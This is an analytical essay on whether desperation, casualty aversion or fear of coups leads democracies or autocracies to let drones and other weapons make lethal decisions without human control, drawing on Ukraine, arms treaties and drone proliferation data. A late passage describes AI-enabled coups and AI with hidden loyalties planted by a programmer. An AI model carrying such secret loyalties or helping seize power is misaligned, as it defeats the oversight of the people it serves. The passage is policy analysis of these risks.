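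Downes's sequence does not fit this case well, because the United States had been at war for less than a month and had not yet tired of it. During 1941, American naval officers had considered whether submarines should sink merchant ships without warning. Merchant ships now carried guns and radios, so a submarine that surfaced to give warning would be easy to sink, and Japan could not survive without imports. Pearl Harbor made it politically acceptable to act on a military judgment that many of the officers had already reached. It also crippled the battleships, which left submarines among the few weapons ready to attack with. In written testimony for the Nuremberg trials, Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded in the Pacific, said his submarines had attacked without warning from the first day of the war with Japan. The judges then chose not to base the German admiral Karl Dönitz's sentence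 on his breaches of the submarine rules.

Under Stark's order, a captain at his periscope still chose each ship to attack, but he no longer had to stop a merchant ship and find out what she was, as the old rules required. He gave up that check because it put his own boat in danger. A drone pilot who has to keep a radio link open to look again at a target faces a similar trade-off.

Anti-personnel mines come even closer to delegating the decision to kill, because the victim sets them off. The treaty that bans them, signed in Ottawa in 1997, covers mines that explode when a person touches them or comes near. It does not cover charges that a watching soldier fires by hand, even if the explosive is the same. For this one weapon, the treaty in effect requires a human to make each lethal decision, although its supporters were mostly thinking of the farmers and children who step on mines years after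 a war.

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines. They said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their forces needed freedom to choose their weapons. Finland announced on 1 April that it also intended to leave. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February.

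None of the five was at war, but they feared a future war in which a small army would have to hold a long border against a large one. They left by ordinary democratic means. Finland's parliament voted 157 to 18 to leave, and Latvia's voted 66 to 14. This counts against the idea that legislatures and open debate will protect a rule about human decisions, at least when the threat comes from a neighboring country and the weapon is cheap and familiar. But the threat did not make leaving inevitable, because Norway also borders Russia and stayed in.

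The withdrawals do not prove that democracies drop rules faster than autocracies. Russia, which has mined Ukraine on an enormous scale, never joined the treaty and so could not withdraw from it. The treaty's drafters seem to have expected desperate states to try to leave, because a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is fighting a war. Ukraine, a member, got around this in July 2025 by declaring that it was suspending the treaty, although the text does not provide for suspension.

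### Why a jammed drone needs software

Ukraine is the best available test of how desperation affects human control of weapons, because it has fought for its existence since February 2022 and builds and uses drones by the million. It is a less clear test of how democracies behave, because its 2018 Polity score was 4, below the 6 that marks a democracy, and martial law has ruled out elections since the full-scale invasion. In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed his popular defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. Thousands of Ukrainians protested for weeks, and in August Fedorov called for wartime elections (Farrell 2026, *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative*).

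So the public can still put pressure on its government, but in this case it rallied behind Fedorov, who wants more machines in the war and had made his name partly with a drone programme. At a conference in September he set a goal of having a humanoid robot kill an enemy soldier within six months.

The technical pressure to give up human control comes from jamming. A jammer drowns out the pilot's commands by broadcasting noise on the frequency that carries them. Signal strength falls with the square of distance, so the jammer gains the advantage as the drone approaches it. Suppose the pilot is ten kilometres away and her target, a tank, carries a jammer as powerful as her transmitter. When the drone is a hundred metres from the tank, the pilot is a hundred times further from the drone than the jammer is, so the jammer's signal reaches it ten thousand times more strongly than hers. Real links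 do better because they use directional antennas and switch frequency many times a second. Hills and buildings can also break a link without any jamming. Either way, a drone is most likely to lose contact with its pilot near the end of its attack, after she has chosen the target.

Each side keeps looking for ways around the other's jamming. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's Australian Army study based on 38 interviews, describes how small attack drones moved from two main frequencies in 2023 to a band from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, more than the jammers along the front could cover. Neither side could rely on any radio fix for long, and two longer-lasting remedies spread.

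One way to avoid jamming is to steer the drone through an optical fibre instead of by radio. The drone unspools the fibre, which is about as thin as a hair, as it flies. Ukraine first documented Russian drones of this kind in March 2024 and copied them within a week. By January 2026, fibre-optic drones typically flew 15 to 25 kilometres. But the heavy spool leaves less weight for explosives, and the fibre catches on trees.

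The other remedy is terminal guidance, software that locks on to a target the pilot has marked. Automatic target recognition now works at about one kilometre on average in combat, up from 300 metres, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report for the Washington think tank CSIS by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour covers that kilometre in a minute, during which nobody may be able to call off the attack.

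### What Ukrainian crews leave to the machine

Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Ukraine contracted nearly two million drones in 2024, of which only about 10,000 certainly had AI guidance. The software has spread since, but Reuters' *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (June 2026) still described the drones as mostly flown by pilots.

In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Jack" described how people and software usually divide the work. The software tracks a target, helps with navigation, locks on and guides the final approach, but a person still chooses the target. He called this "task-level autonomy" and said it fell short of an independent killer robot.

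The Khartiia brigade uses a more capable drone, the Bumblebee, made by former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), an interview about drone autonomy, the drone's software can pick out one particular target from a large set, lock on and carry the attack through. It can work with or without a pilot, including under jamming. What the brigade lets it do without a pilot is unclear from the brigade's account.

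Nearly all of Ukraine's ground robots are remote-controlled, usually over a Starlink satellite connection. Farrell (2026) reports in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* that operators completed more than 30,000 missions with them in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January. That count includes supply runs and the evacuation of wounded soldiers.

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, says that around the middle of 2024 Ukrainian forces near Chasiv Yar launched ten quadcopters in a setting called "Terminator mode". The drones cut their own communication links, searched for targets and attacked without anyone approving the targets. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* quotes him as saying that "everything it sees will be killed". Crews who later flew ordinary drones over the area found that the attack had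 hit a couple of Russian soldiers and a truck.

The only public evidence for the attack is the word of Kokhanovskyy, who works in the industry that sells such drones. The government has not confirmed it and has good reason not to. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) notes that Ukraine officially fields no weapon that selects and attacks targets without human involvement. If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, then about two years into the full-scale invasion, a state under existential threat let machines make some lethal decisions without a human. But it did so in a trial with ten drones, and by late 2026 nobody had shown that the practice had become routine.

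### What the rules and the officials say

Ukraine's defence ministry rules forbid fully autonomous operation and require a human to verify targets in the final stages of an interception, according to UNITED24 Media, a state-supported outlet. The same article reports that Ukraine has no overall policy on autonomous weapons.

Terminal guidance makes the rule hard to apply. If jamming cuts the link a kilometre out, nobody can verify the target in the final stage, so crews can comply only if the pilot's earlier choice of target counts as verification. That reading is reasonable when the target is a tank on an open road and the drone arrives thirty seconds later, but less so if the drone loses the tank behind a barn and starts tracking another vehicle on the far side.

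Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, founded in March 2026, has described both Ukraine's restraint on autonomy and the pressure against it. In April he told the Associated Press (2026) that AI is "about our survival", because Ukraine has to decide faster than its enemy, but that the aim was "not about reaching 100% autonomy". In June he told Reuters that AI systems could eventually work faster than the humans who approve their proposals, so that human approval would slow decisions down. He asked how the humans could keep up, but did not suggest removing them.

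His larger project is a single system that would recommend decisions to commanders at every level from frontline units to strategic command. If officers approve its recommendations in a hurry, they may delegate more to machines than they do with the drones.

In an interview with GZERO Media for *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, Bondar said the armed forces keep people in the decision because every branch she had spoken to distrusted the technology. Developers can already combine a chip that recognises targets with one that flies the drone, but the forces do not let the combined system operate autonomously because it still makes too many mistakes and raises too many false alarms.

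Identification errors matter much more once software has to search for targets. Suppose the software correctly identifies 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilian ones. On a road at the front that carries only military traffic, it would flag no civilian vehicles because there are none. On a road behind the front with ten military vehicles and two hundred civilian ones, it would flag nine or ten military vehicles and ten civilian ones, so about half of its attacks would hit civilians. A pilot who marks the target first avoids most of these mistakes, even if the same software then flies the drone.

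If Ukraine's armed forces keep humans in the decision because the software makes mistakes, they may stop when it makes fewer. One of Molloy's interviewees also pointed to "pretty substantial legal barriers", which better software would not remove. But another, from an interceptor unit, said that all the producers were working towards fully autonomous interceptors and were "not there yet". Interceptors are the easiest case for removing the pilot, since they usually target drones, which have nobody aboard.

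### How well the software works

CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage their targets from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. A crew would then need one or two drones for each success instead of five to ten. That is a very large gain for an army short of both pilots and shells, and flying less gives the enemy fewer chances to find the crew. Molloy writes that drone operators have become the most valuable target on the battlefield.

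However, the estimate is weaker evidence than it looks. It gives round numbers for a mixture of drones and conditions, and a crew may well save its better drones for the better opportunities. CSIS also concedes that precision is not very high, since Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than on a specific point. Above all, success here means reaching a target, so the figures don't measure how often the target was the wrong one. Even if they are right, they support using software to finish an attack a human has chosen, but they don't show that software chooses targets well.

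### Threat, jamming or too few soldiers?

Ukraine faces an existential threat, heavy jamming and a shortage of soldiers. The threat alone cannot explain when Ukraine adopted AI guidance, because the threat was already extreme in 2022 and AI guidance was still rare in 2024.

Fibre-optic drones are the war's best evidence for separating the effect of threat from that of jamming, because their cable is a cheap way to avoid jamming while keeping the pilot in control. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that they made up 70 per cent of the drones the National Guard used by September 2026, up from about a fifth. If desperation had made Ukrainians keen to be rid of the pilot, they would hardly have gone to such trouble to keep him connected. Software has the advantage in woods and at long range, where the cable does badly.

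The shortage of soldiers has also led mostly to remote control. Ground robots replace drivers and stretcher-bearers on roads where a truck would not survive, but an operator still steers them. In the spring of 2026 Ukraine began to let interceptor pilots work from Kyiv, Lviv or even abroad, which protects the pilots while still relying on their judgment. Only a shortage of pilots would be a reason to remove people from the decision. Developers are testing swarms that would ease the burden on operators, and these will make removing people more tempting, since one person cannot choose targets for fifty drones that attack together.

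The threat probably mainly affects what people will excuse. The AI and war scholar Andrew Hoskins told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop was "a nonsensical argument", because operators come under pressure to defer to the machine. He also said that a state facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". The five countries that left the mine treaty support the second remark, because they loosened a rule under threat alone, without jamming or losses. In Ukraine, jamming and shortages seem to determine which tasks go to software, while the threat makes it harder to object.

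### Would an autocracy hold out longer?

Autocracies do the same things when they are desperate. Germany's decision in January 1917 to sink merchant ships without warning fits Downes's mechanism as well as the British blockade does. The Kaiser and his commanders could override the elected parliament, and they took the risk after two and a half years of attrition because the navy promised that Britain would sue for peace within five months. Russia does not face conquest today, yet it too uses drones that lock on to a target and keep homing after they lose the link to their operator, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*. This suggests that jamming can lead states under either kind of regime to adopt terminal guidance, even without an existential threat.

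Desperation does not always override restraint, either. In 1940, when a German invasion looked likely, British commanders planned to use poison gas on the landing beaches, although Britain had promised not to use it first. In 1944 Winston Churchill asked for a calculation of whether using gas would benefit Britain, and his military advisers talked him out of it. Nazi Germany did not use gas against the armies closing in on it, even as it lost the war. Both governments had reason to fear retaliation with gas, and that seems to have restrained the dictatorship in defeat at least as much as it restrained the democracy.

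Downes's results do not show whether democracies drop rules sooner or later than autocracies, because he compared whether states adopted a strategy, not when. Testing this would require knowing the month in which each state at war dropped a given rule and how badly the war was going by then. The sample would have to include states that never dropped the rule, because leaving them out would make states look quicker to drop it than they are.

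Even then, the answer could depend on whether endurance is measured by time or by losses. A democracy might drop a rule in the tenth month of a war, after losing one per cent of its young men, while an autocracy drops the same rule in the fifth month, after losing three per cent. The democracy would have kept the rule for longer but dropped it after proportionally smaller losses.

Ukraine and Russia are the natural pair to compare. Russia had fibre-optic drones first, by a week or so on the public record. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. LB.ua reports that analysis of the wreckage showed the drone had chosen that target itself. Kokhanovskyy's ten quadcopters, if they flew as he says, had attacked soldiers about two years earlier. But the Ukrainian date comes from a developer who volunteered it, and the Russian one from debris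 that Ukrainians happened to recover. Russian crews may have flown drones that choose their own targets long before Ukrainians recovered wreckage that revealed it.

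## Does aversion to casualties make democracies keener on machines?

Ukraine did not choose its war, but rich democracies could have stayed out of most of the wars they have fought since 1945. In such wars, a government worries less about being conquered than about how many of its soldiers' deaths the public will accept. Some political scientists think this worry gives democracies a reason to prefer machines to soldiers even when they are not desperate.

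The idea starts from Immanuel Kant's argument in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that citizens who had to fight a war and pay for it "would be very cautious in commencing such a poor game" if they could decide whether to start one. Many later scholars took this as a reason to expect democracies to avoid war. Sauer and Schornig pointed out in 2012 that Kant's citizens consider only what they would lose, so they may agree to a war if they expect to lose little.

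Voters in a democracy also tend to want wars that respect the law, which is hard to combine with saving soldiers. In the 1999 Kosovo war, NATO kept its pilots high enough to avoid Serbian air defences, which made their bombing less accurate. A drone could have flown lower without risking a pilot's life. Drones can also circle for hours until civilians have left and then fire a small missile, and governments expected them to cost less than fighter jets. Sauer and Schornig, who doubt both the savings and the precision, argue that drones therefore look like a "silver bullet" to democratic leaders.

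In *Democratic Militarism* (2014), the political scientist Jonathan Caverley gives a reason that has more to do with taxes. If a weapons programme costs $600 per person and the average income is $60,000, a flat income tax of one per cent will fund it. In an unequal country the voter in the middle may earn only $40,000, so she pays $400 for $600 worth of weapons, and she would pay even less under a progressive tax. Soldiers are a worse bargain for her, because families like hers supply many of them. She should therefore want an army with a lot of equipment and few soldiers, and she should be readier to use it, since its wars would take little of her money and put few members of families like hers at risk.

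Caverley's argument implies that unequal democracies should be the keenest on machines, while Sauer and Schornig's applies to any democracy that fights wars of choice. Both arguments depend on how voters react to deaths.

### Do deaths cost a government support?

John Mueller compared opinion polls with casualty figures from the American wars in Korea and Vietnam in *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973). Each time the number of American casualties grew tenfold, support for the war fell by about 15 percentage points. Going from 100 casualties to 1,000 therefore reduced support about as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. If this pattern holds generally, a government has the most to gain by avoiding the first few hundred casualties, as it might in a small war fought mainly with drones. But casualties mounted as both wars dragged on, so their effect is hard to separate from war-weariness.

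Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler disputed the idea that the public judges wars mainly by their casualties. In *Success Matters* (2006), they used polls about the Iraq war, including some they had designed. Americans tolerated more deaths if they thought the war was right, and above all if they expected to win. If voters mind deaths mostly when a war seems to be failing, a weapon that saves soldiers without bringing victory closer only delays the loss of public support. Sauer and Schornig mention critics who thought American drone strikes along the Afghan–Pakistani border angered local people enough to strengthen the militants. If so, drones might prolong the kind of inconclusive war that Gelpi's team would expect voters to turn against.

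Governments averse to casualties also have more than one way to keep their soldiers out of danger. Sauer and Schornig describe democracies hiring private military companies, whose dead attract less attention, and giving air support to local allies who fight on the ground. Valentino and colleagues found that highly democratic states lost fewer of their own people in wars from 1900 to 2005, but in nearly all of those wars no state had an armed drone.

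### Do drones make force more popular?

The political scientists James Walsh and Marcus Schulzke ran survey experiments for *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), expecting drone strikes to be more popular than ground operations because drones protect soldiers. Their American respondents did prefer drone strikes. But the description of the drone strike also said that it would put no military personnel at risk, so either the drone or that statement could explain the preference.

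*Comparative public attitudes about drone strikes* (Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein 2025), published in *Foreign Policy Analysis*, reports experiments from 2022 with 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany. Everyone read an invented news story in which al Qaeda, from bases in Yemen, had tried to bomb an airliner from the reader's own country. Some read that their government planned to attack the bases with paratroopers, and others that it planned to use missiles fired from drones. Another group read about the drone plan and was also told that no military personnel would be at risk. Everyone then rated the plan from 1 (definitely should not go ahead) to 7 (definitely should).

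Average support for the strike was 3.77 with paratroopers, 4.00 with drones, and 4.06 with drones and the reminder. The preference for drones over paratroopers was statistically significant but small, at about a tenth of a standard deviation. The reminder made people think the attack was less likely to kill their own soldiers, but it hardly changed their support. On another seven-point scale, they rated that likelihood at 5.07 for paratroopers, 3.99 for drones, and 3.46 for drones with the reminder. A sentence saying that drone strikes had often killed civilians had a stronger effect, lowering support by about a quarter of a standard deviation, roughly twice the advantage that drones with the reminder had over paratroopers.

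This weakens but does not refute the claim that voters want drones because drones save soldiers. As Alparone and colleagues note, people may accept losses in order to stop a group like al Qaeda, and they might be more averse to casualties in a war with a less popular purpose. A raid also differs from a missile strike in ways unrelated to risk, since paratroopers can take prisoners or get trapped. Nobody in the experiment read about crewed jets, which would face little danger over Yemen, so the results cannot show whether people prefer uncrewed aircraft to crewed ones or just want to avoid a ground attack.

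The preference for drones came mainly from Poland, which borders Ukraine and which the researchers had classed as facing a direct threat, while in Germany there was no significant difference. German politicians had been just as lukewarm about armed drones, and for years the armed forces flew drones only for reconnaissance. Soldiers testified at hearings that without armed drones they could only watch attacks on their comrades. Norbert Walter-Borjans, then co-leader of the Social Democrats, answered that the line between defending soldiers' lives and "killing with a joystick" was extremely thin. Parliamentary committees approved missiles for the drones in April 2022, a few weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A democracy anxious about casualties had thus gone without a weapon that might have protected its troops, and the threat from Russia seems to have done more to change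 its policy than the risk to soldiers abroad.

Leaders may respond to the lack of risk more strongly than voters do. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth $130 million. President Trump called off retaliatory air strikes because, he said, they were "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, mention war games in which military decision-makers favoured harsher responses to the loss of a crewed aircraft than of a drone.

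The absence of risk to its own troops can also make it easier for a government to start fighting. In 2011 President Obama's lawyers argued that he did not need Congress's authorization for the air campaign in Libya, partly because no American ground troops were involved and the risk of American casualties was low. But most of the aircraft that bombed Libya had pilots, so governments could make this argument without drones. According to Penn Today's *Penn Researcher Illustrates Impact of Drone Usage in Areas of Conflict*, Michael Horowitz has argued that drones make "some states, especially democracies," more likely to attack suspected militants, because no pilot can die. His claim is about how often democracies use force, and does not address whether people or machines choose the targets.

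### Who acquires armed drones?

If casualty aversion makes democracies want uncrewed weapons, they should acquire them sooner than other states. Sauer and Schornig counted 34 countries with medium or heavy drones in the 2011 edition of *The Military Balance*, a yearbook of the world's armed forces. Of these, 24 scored 6 or more on the Polity index, its threshold for a democracy. Most of the drones carried no weapons. Polity at the time rated somewhat more than half of the world's states as democracies, so about 19 of the 34 would have been democracies if regime type made no difference. Wealth could easily explain the surplus of about five.

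Sauer and Schornig anticipated the objection about wealth. They replied that every country's defence budget is limited, and that in 2004 the US Army gave up the Comanche, a fast and stealthy helicopter, and turned to drones that were slower and easier to detect. So technology alone did not decide the Army's choice. But the example does not show that an autocracy with the same budget would have kept the helicopter.

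Fuhrmann and Horowitz built the first systematic dataset on the spread of drones for *Droning On* (2017). States facing territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek drones, and technological capacity strongly predicted which states got the most sophisticated ones. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drone programmes.

That result shows why it matters how a study groups regimes. Suppose 10 of 100 democracies, 5 of 50 autocracies and none of 50 mixed regimes start a programme. Comparing democracies with all other regimes would make democracies look twice as keen, at 10 per cent against 5, even though autocracies also start programmes at a rate of 10 per cent.

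In *Who's prone to drone?* (2022), Horowitz, Fuhrmann and Joshua Schwartz tracked which states pursued and acquired armed drones each year from 1994 to 2019. Regime type had no significant effect up to 2010. From 2011, non-democracies were significantly more likely to both pursue and obtain armed drones. They were more than four times as likely as democracies to pursue armed drones, according to ThePrint's *China has become a major exporter of armed drones*, and more than eight times as likely to obtain them, according to the three researchers' article on China's exports.

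The finding for the earlier years rests on three cases, too few to establish a pattern. Only the United States, Britain and Israel, all democracies, had armed drones before 2011. Another 18 countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019. Eleven bought from China, and nine of those were non-democracies when they first did so. The United States supplied only France.

The researchers attribute the change to what China was willing to sell. In 1987 the United States and its allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement to limit exports of missiles that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. It strongly discourages exports of anything that can carry more than 500 kilograms further than 300 kilometres. The agreement treated drones like missiles because drones in 1987 flew mostly one-way or over very short distances. The rule therefore also covered Predators and Reapers,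 even though they fly home after their missions. China never joined, and says the drones it exports fall just below the limits.

China also sets fewer conditions on how buyers use its drones. American policy from 2015 required buyers to obey international law and barred them from using drones for unlawful force against their own people. Jordan, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates asked the United States for armed drones, were refused, and bought Chinese ones. Justin Bronk, an air-power analyst, said in The Wire China's *The Drone Dealer* (2021) that the American refusal to export had been the main barrier in the market.

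A country can acquire a drone only if someone will sell it one or it can build its own, so a list of owners is a poor guide to who wants drones. If China had not been selling them, the four countries that the Americans turned away might have looked uninterested. The eightfold gap after 2011 therefore doesn't show that autocracies wanted armed drones eight times as much as democracies did, nor do the three democratic owners before 2011 show that democracies wanted them more. The fourfold gap in pursuit is closer to a measure of desire, although a government that expects a refusal may never ask. A change in who was selling drones fits the data at least as well as the interpretation in War on the Rocks, which took research on the spread of drones as a sign that autocrats were already turning to machines because they distrust soldiers, as Robert Work had predicted.

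This explanation can be checked against what happened when the suppliers changed again. In July 2020 the United States reinterpreted the 1987 agreement to make drones flying slower than 800 kilometres an hour easier to export. UAS Vision's *CNAS Releases Open Source Dataset on Drone Proliferation* reports that Turkey overtook China as a seller by 2021, and that all six countries that acquired military drones for the first time in 2022 bought Turkey's Bayraktar TB2. Poland, a democracy, had ordered 24 of them. Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) reports that the Netherlands, Spain and Italy had armed their American-supplied drones within the previous two years. Democracies evidently wanted armed drones too once they could get them from suppliers they trusted. The 2022 study's data end before these purchases, which would probably shrink the gap it found.

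Armed drones are now common enough that owning them is weaker evidence about a country than it used to be. More than forty states operate large ones, and 22 of those states have acquired them since the start of 2021, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proliferation of armed drones continues apace resulting in numerous civilian casualties*. Schwartz, Chin and Bartos count 40 states that used drones of any size in conflict in 2023, up from 16 in 2018. Not every buyer is trying to avoid casualties, either. The 2022 study also found that states seeking status were more likely to pursue armed drones.

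### Does the argument reach the operator?

Casualty aversion may lead democracies to buy drones, but it gives them no reason to replace a Reaper's operator, who can already work safely from a base in Nevada.

Sauer and Schornig do predict that drones will become autonomous, but their reason is that war will become so fast that waiting for a human will be an unacceptable disadvantage. That applies to any army that faces a fast enemy, whoever governs it, so their argument about democracies explains why those states buy drones but not why they would remove the operator.

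Casualty aversion might instead favor autonomy through its effect on manpower. The roboticists Arkin and Sukhatme (2015), in *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems*, list among the military advantages of autonomy that one soldier can do the work of many. This lets a state avoid conscription, which they call "a politically indelicate issue". A democracy that cannot recruit enough volunteers may prefer buying software to drafting its voters' children. But some democracies, such as Finland and Israel, conscript with broad public consent, and autocrats can find conscription awkward too. After Russia's unpopular mobilization of September 2022, the Kremlin relied mostly on paid volunteers.

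The need for manpower also depends on which jobs the software replaces. Sauer and Schornig cite an estimate that one Predator or Reaper can require up to 170 people to launch, fly, recover and repair it and to handle the images it collects. Software that decided when to fire would replace only one or two of them, while software that watched the video could replace many more. A democracy short of people would therefore have reason to automate video monitoring first. This would still delegate the first step of the lethal decision, finding a possible target.

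Small attack drones need fewer people each, but armies use them in far greater numbers. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites a forecast that Ukraine's drone production would roughly double in 2025, to more than 4.5 million. Factories may be able to double their output faster than an army can double its number of skilled pilots.

Swarms make it harder, but not impossible, for a person to approve every attack. Suppose thirty drones reach an armoured column within the same minute, and an operator needs five seconds to check each target. One operator can check twelve targets in that minute, so three could check them all. An army with enough operators and a working radio link can therefore keep a person approving every attack. Autonomy becomes hard to resist when either is missing, and an autocracy can run short of operators or lose the link too.

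Casualty aversion bears directly on autonomy when the operators themselves are in danger. Crews flying small drones work within the enemy's reach, and their radio signals can give away their position. If software finishes the attack, the crew can stop transmitting and leave sooner. Infantry clearing buildings and tunnels have a similar problem, because thick walls block the signals they would need to steer a robot from a safe distance. A government that badly wanted to avoid casualties could have good reason to let a robot act alone there. But militaries can also protect drone crews while leaving the decision to them, for example by placing the antenna far from the pilot or letting pilots work from another city, as Ukraine does with some interceptors.

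Remote control fails mostly in wars against capable armies, while casualty aversion matters most in wars of choice, which democracies usually fight against weaker enemies. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016), in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*, judged that drones would rarely decide wars between states, because air defences could shoot them down, but that states would go on using them against terrorists and domestic opponents. Their judgement fits the large, remotely piloted drones of the time better than Ukraine's small ones. Militants usually cannot jam a drone's radio link. A stronger enemy can, but Sauer and Schornig themselves say that the public will accept heavy losses in a war for survival.

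An American war with China over Taiwan could combine aversion to casualties with disrupted communications. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) came out of research that included how drones might matter in such a war. Because the United States could stay out, American voters might well ask why their soldiers were dying. China could jam radio links and attack satellites, so saving soldiers could require weapons that work without an operator. But China would face American jamming too, which would give it its own reason to let its drones choose targets.

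## Do autocrats have a special reason to prefer machines to soldiers?

While democracies may want machines to avoid losing soldiers, autocrats may want them because soldiers disobey, as Robert Work suggested in 2015, and sometimes overthrow their rulers. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) follows the political scientist Milan Svolik in naming revolutions and palace coups as the two main threats to authoritarian regimes. Weapons that need fewer soldiers might help a ruler against both.

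Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, observes that autocrats distrust their people and often their armed forces. Fighter pilots could turn their weapons on the regime. If the aircraft had no pilots, a few loyalists could run a squadron from a command post that the regime controls. Horowitz thinks autocrats may at first be sceptical of AI, because they like to centralize the use of force and would not want to hand power to machines. But distrust of their own people could still lead them to embrace it. They might be most tempted to automate nuclear weapons, since fewer people would then be in a position to disobey a launch order out of hidden opposition.

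He offers this as a prediction. His article gives no example of a ruler who bought robots because he feared his officers. His evidence about democracies is that the United States, Britain and Israel regularly call their trained people the key to their success.

Heather Roff, who studies the ethics of autonomous weapons, was more concerned with revolt in a 2016 post on Duck of Minerva. She drew on the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's theory that a leader survives by rewarding a "winning coalition", the people whose support he cannot do without. In a repressive state, that coalition includes the police and soldiers who frighten everyone else, and they expect pay and status in return. A ruler would not have to reward weapons that found their targets through face recognition and online surveillance, and he could even use them to intimidate members of his coalition instead of paying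 them. Roff expected that regimes unable to build such weapons would buy them, if necessary on the black market.

Soldiers sometimes refuse orders. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army, would not lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and went to prison for it. But other officers obeyed, and the army cleared Tiananmen Square. A ruler can survive some disobedience, and may seldom need to order a massacre. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of authoritarian uses of AI, notes that modern authoritarians often manipulate information because it is a cheap alternative to repression.

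### What fear of a coup does to an army

Coup-proofing refers to the measures a ruler takes to keep the armed forces from overthrowing him, which often make them less effective in battle. Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, explains why by comparing how armies handle promotions, training, command and information. An army built to win wars promotes its best officers, trains them hard in large exercises, lets field commanders make decisions, and encourages units to share what they know. These practices would also help plotters. An officer who wins battles gains a following, and a live-fire exercise near the capital is good cover for moving tanks into position. So a ruler who fears a coup sidelines capable officers, restricts training, makes units wait for orders from the top, and discourages officers from talking to one another. His officers also learn not to report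 bad news.

Talmadge's examples include Iraq under much of Saddam Hussein's rule and the Soviet Union from 1937 to 1941. She argues that rulers accept the damage to their armies even with a dangerous enemy at the border, because a coup can remove them overnight, while a war usually leaves some time to adapt. She also compares South Vietnam with the communist North, which was bent on conquering it. Despite that threat, South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, was killed in a coup in 1963.

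The damage is reversible. In *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, Talmadge (2013) argues that Iraq's army improved late in the Iran–Iraq War because Saddam came to see the threats to him differently and changed his policies in all four areas. An autocrat with a weak army can therefore trust his officers more instead of replacing them with machines.

Robots would ease some of the problems Talmadge describes. A drone cannot build a following among the troops, and its video can go straight to headquarters without passing through an officer who is afraid to report a defeat. But robots would not ease the problem of command, because a coup-proofed army sends even small tactical decisions up to headquarters, while a weapon that chooses its own targets does so at the front, possibly out of radio contact. A ruler who is drawn to uncrewed weapons because he fears a coup therefore also has a reason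 to keep them under tight control.

### Why a dictator might hesitate

Many rulers protect themselves by keeping armed services that can check one another, as Iran does with its regular army and its Revolutionary Guard. Talmadge cites research by Erica De Bruin, who found that such rival forces make coup attempts less likely to succeed but not less frequent. A single robotic force run from one command post would remove that protection, because anyone who captured the post would control the whole force. Horowitz acknowledges that his argument conflicts with this practice of dividing the armed forces. A ruler could give each service its own drones, but he would then need several trusted commanders again.

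The people who write the software are another danger. According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, even dictators today depend on others to stay in power, and AI could free a ruler from that dependence by making forces loyal to him alone. But AI could also have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A programmer who hides an instruction in the software may not need to recruit anyone, whereas a general plotting a coup has to recruit other officers, any of whom may inform on him. Autocrats who import their drones, as many do from China, would also have to trust the seller's programmers.

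*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) makes the broader claim that machines can only simulate loyalty. But a dictator may not care whether his guards feel loyal, as long as they obey. The paper's more practical point is that autonomous systems may develop in ways the regime can neither predict nor punish.

A coup is also unusually hard for target-recognition software. In Ukraine the software has to tell a tank from a truck, but in a coup rebel and loyal units have the same tanks and uniforms, and a brigade may change sides within hours. The ruler would have to keep updating the weapons' targets, as he would with human operators. Software could more easily target a crowd of protesters, especially if the ruler did not care whom it hit, so Roff's scenario is technically more plausible than a robot army that defeats a coup by itself.

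### A loyal operator may be enough

Horowitz's command post full of loyalists centralizes command, because fewer people, closer to the ruler, make the decisions. But the loyalists can still choose every target, so this doesn't require letting machines decide whom to kill. Horowitz mentions remotely piloted systems alongside systems that use AI.

A reader who commented on Roff's post argued that remote-controlled robots could help a regime control its own forces even without autonomy. Riot-control robots might need a lot of human supervision, but they would need fewer operators than the riot police they replaced, and digital records would make those operators easier to monitor. The operators could also work unarmed in a few buildings, where a small number of armed loyalists could watch them.

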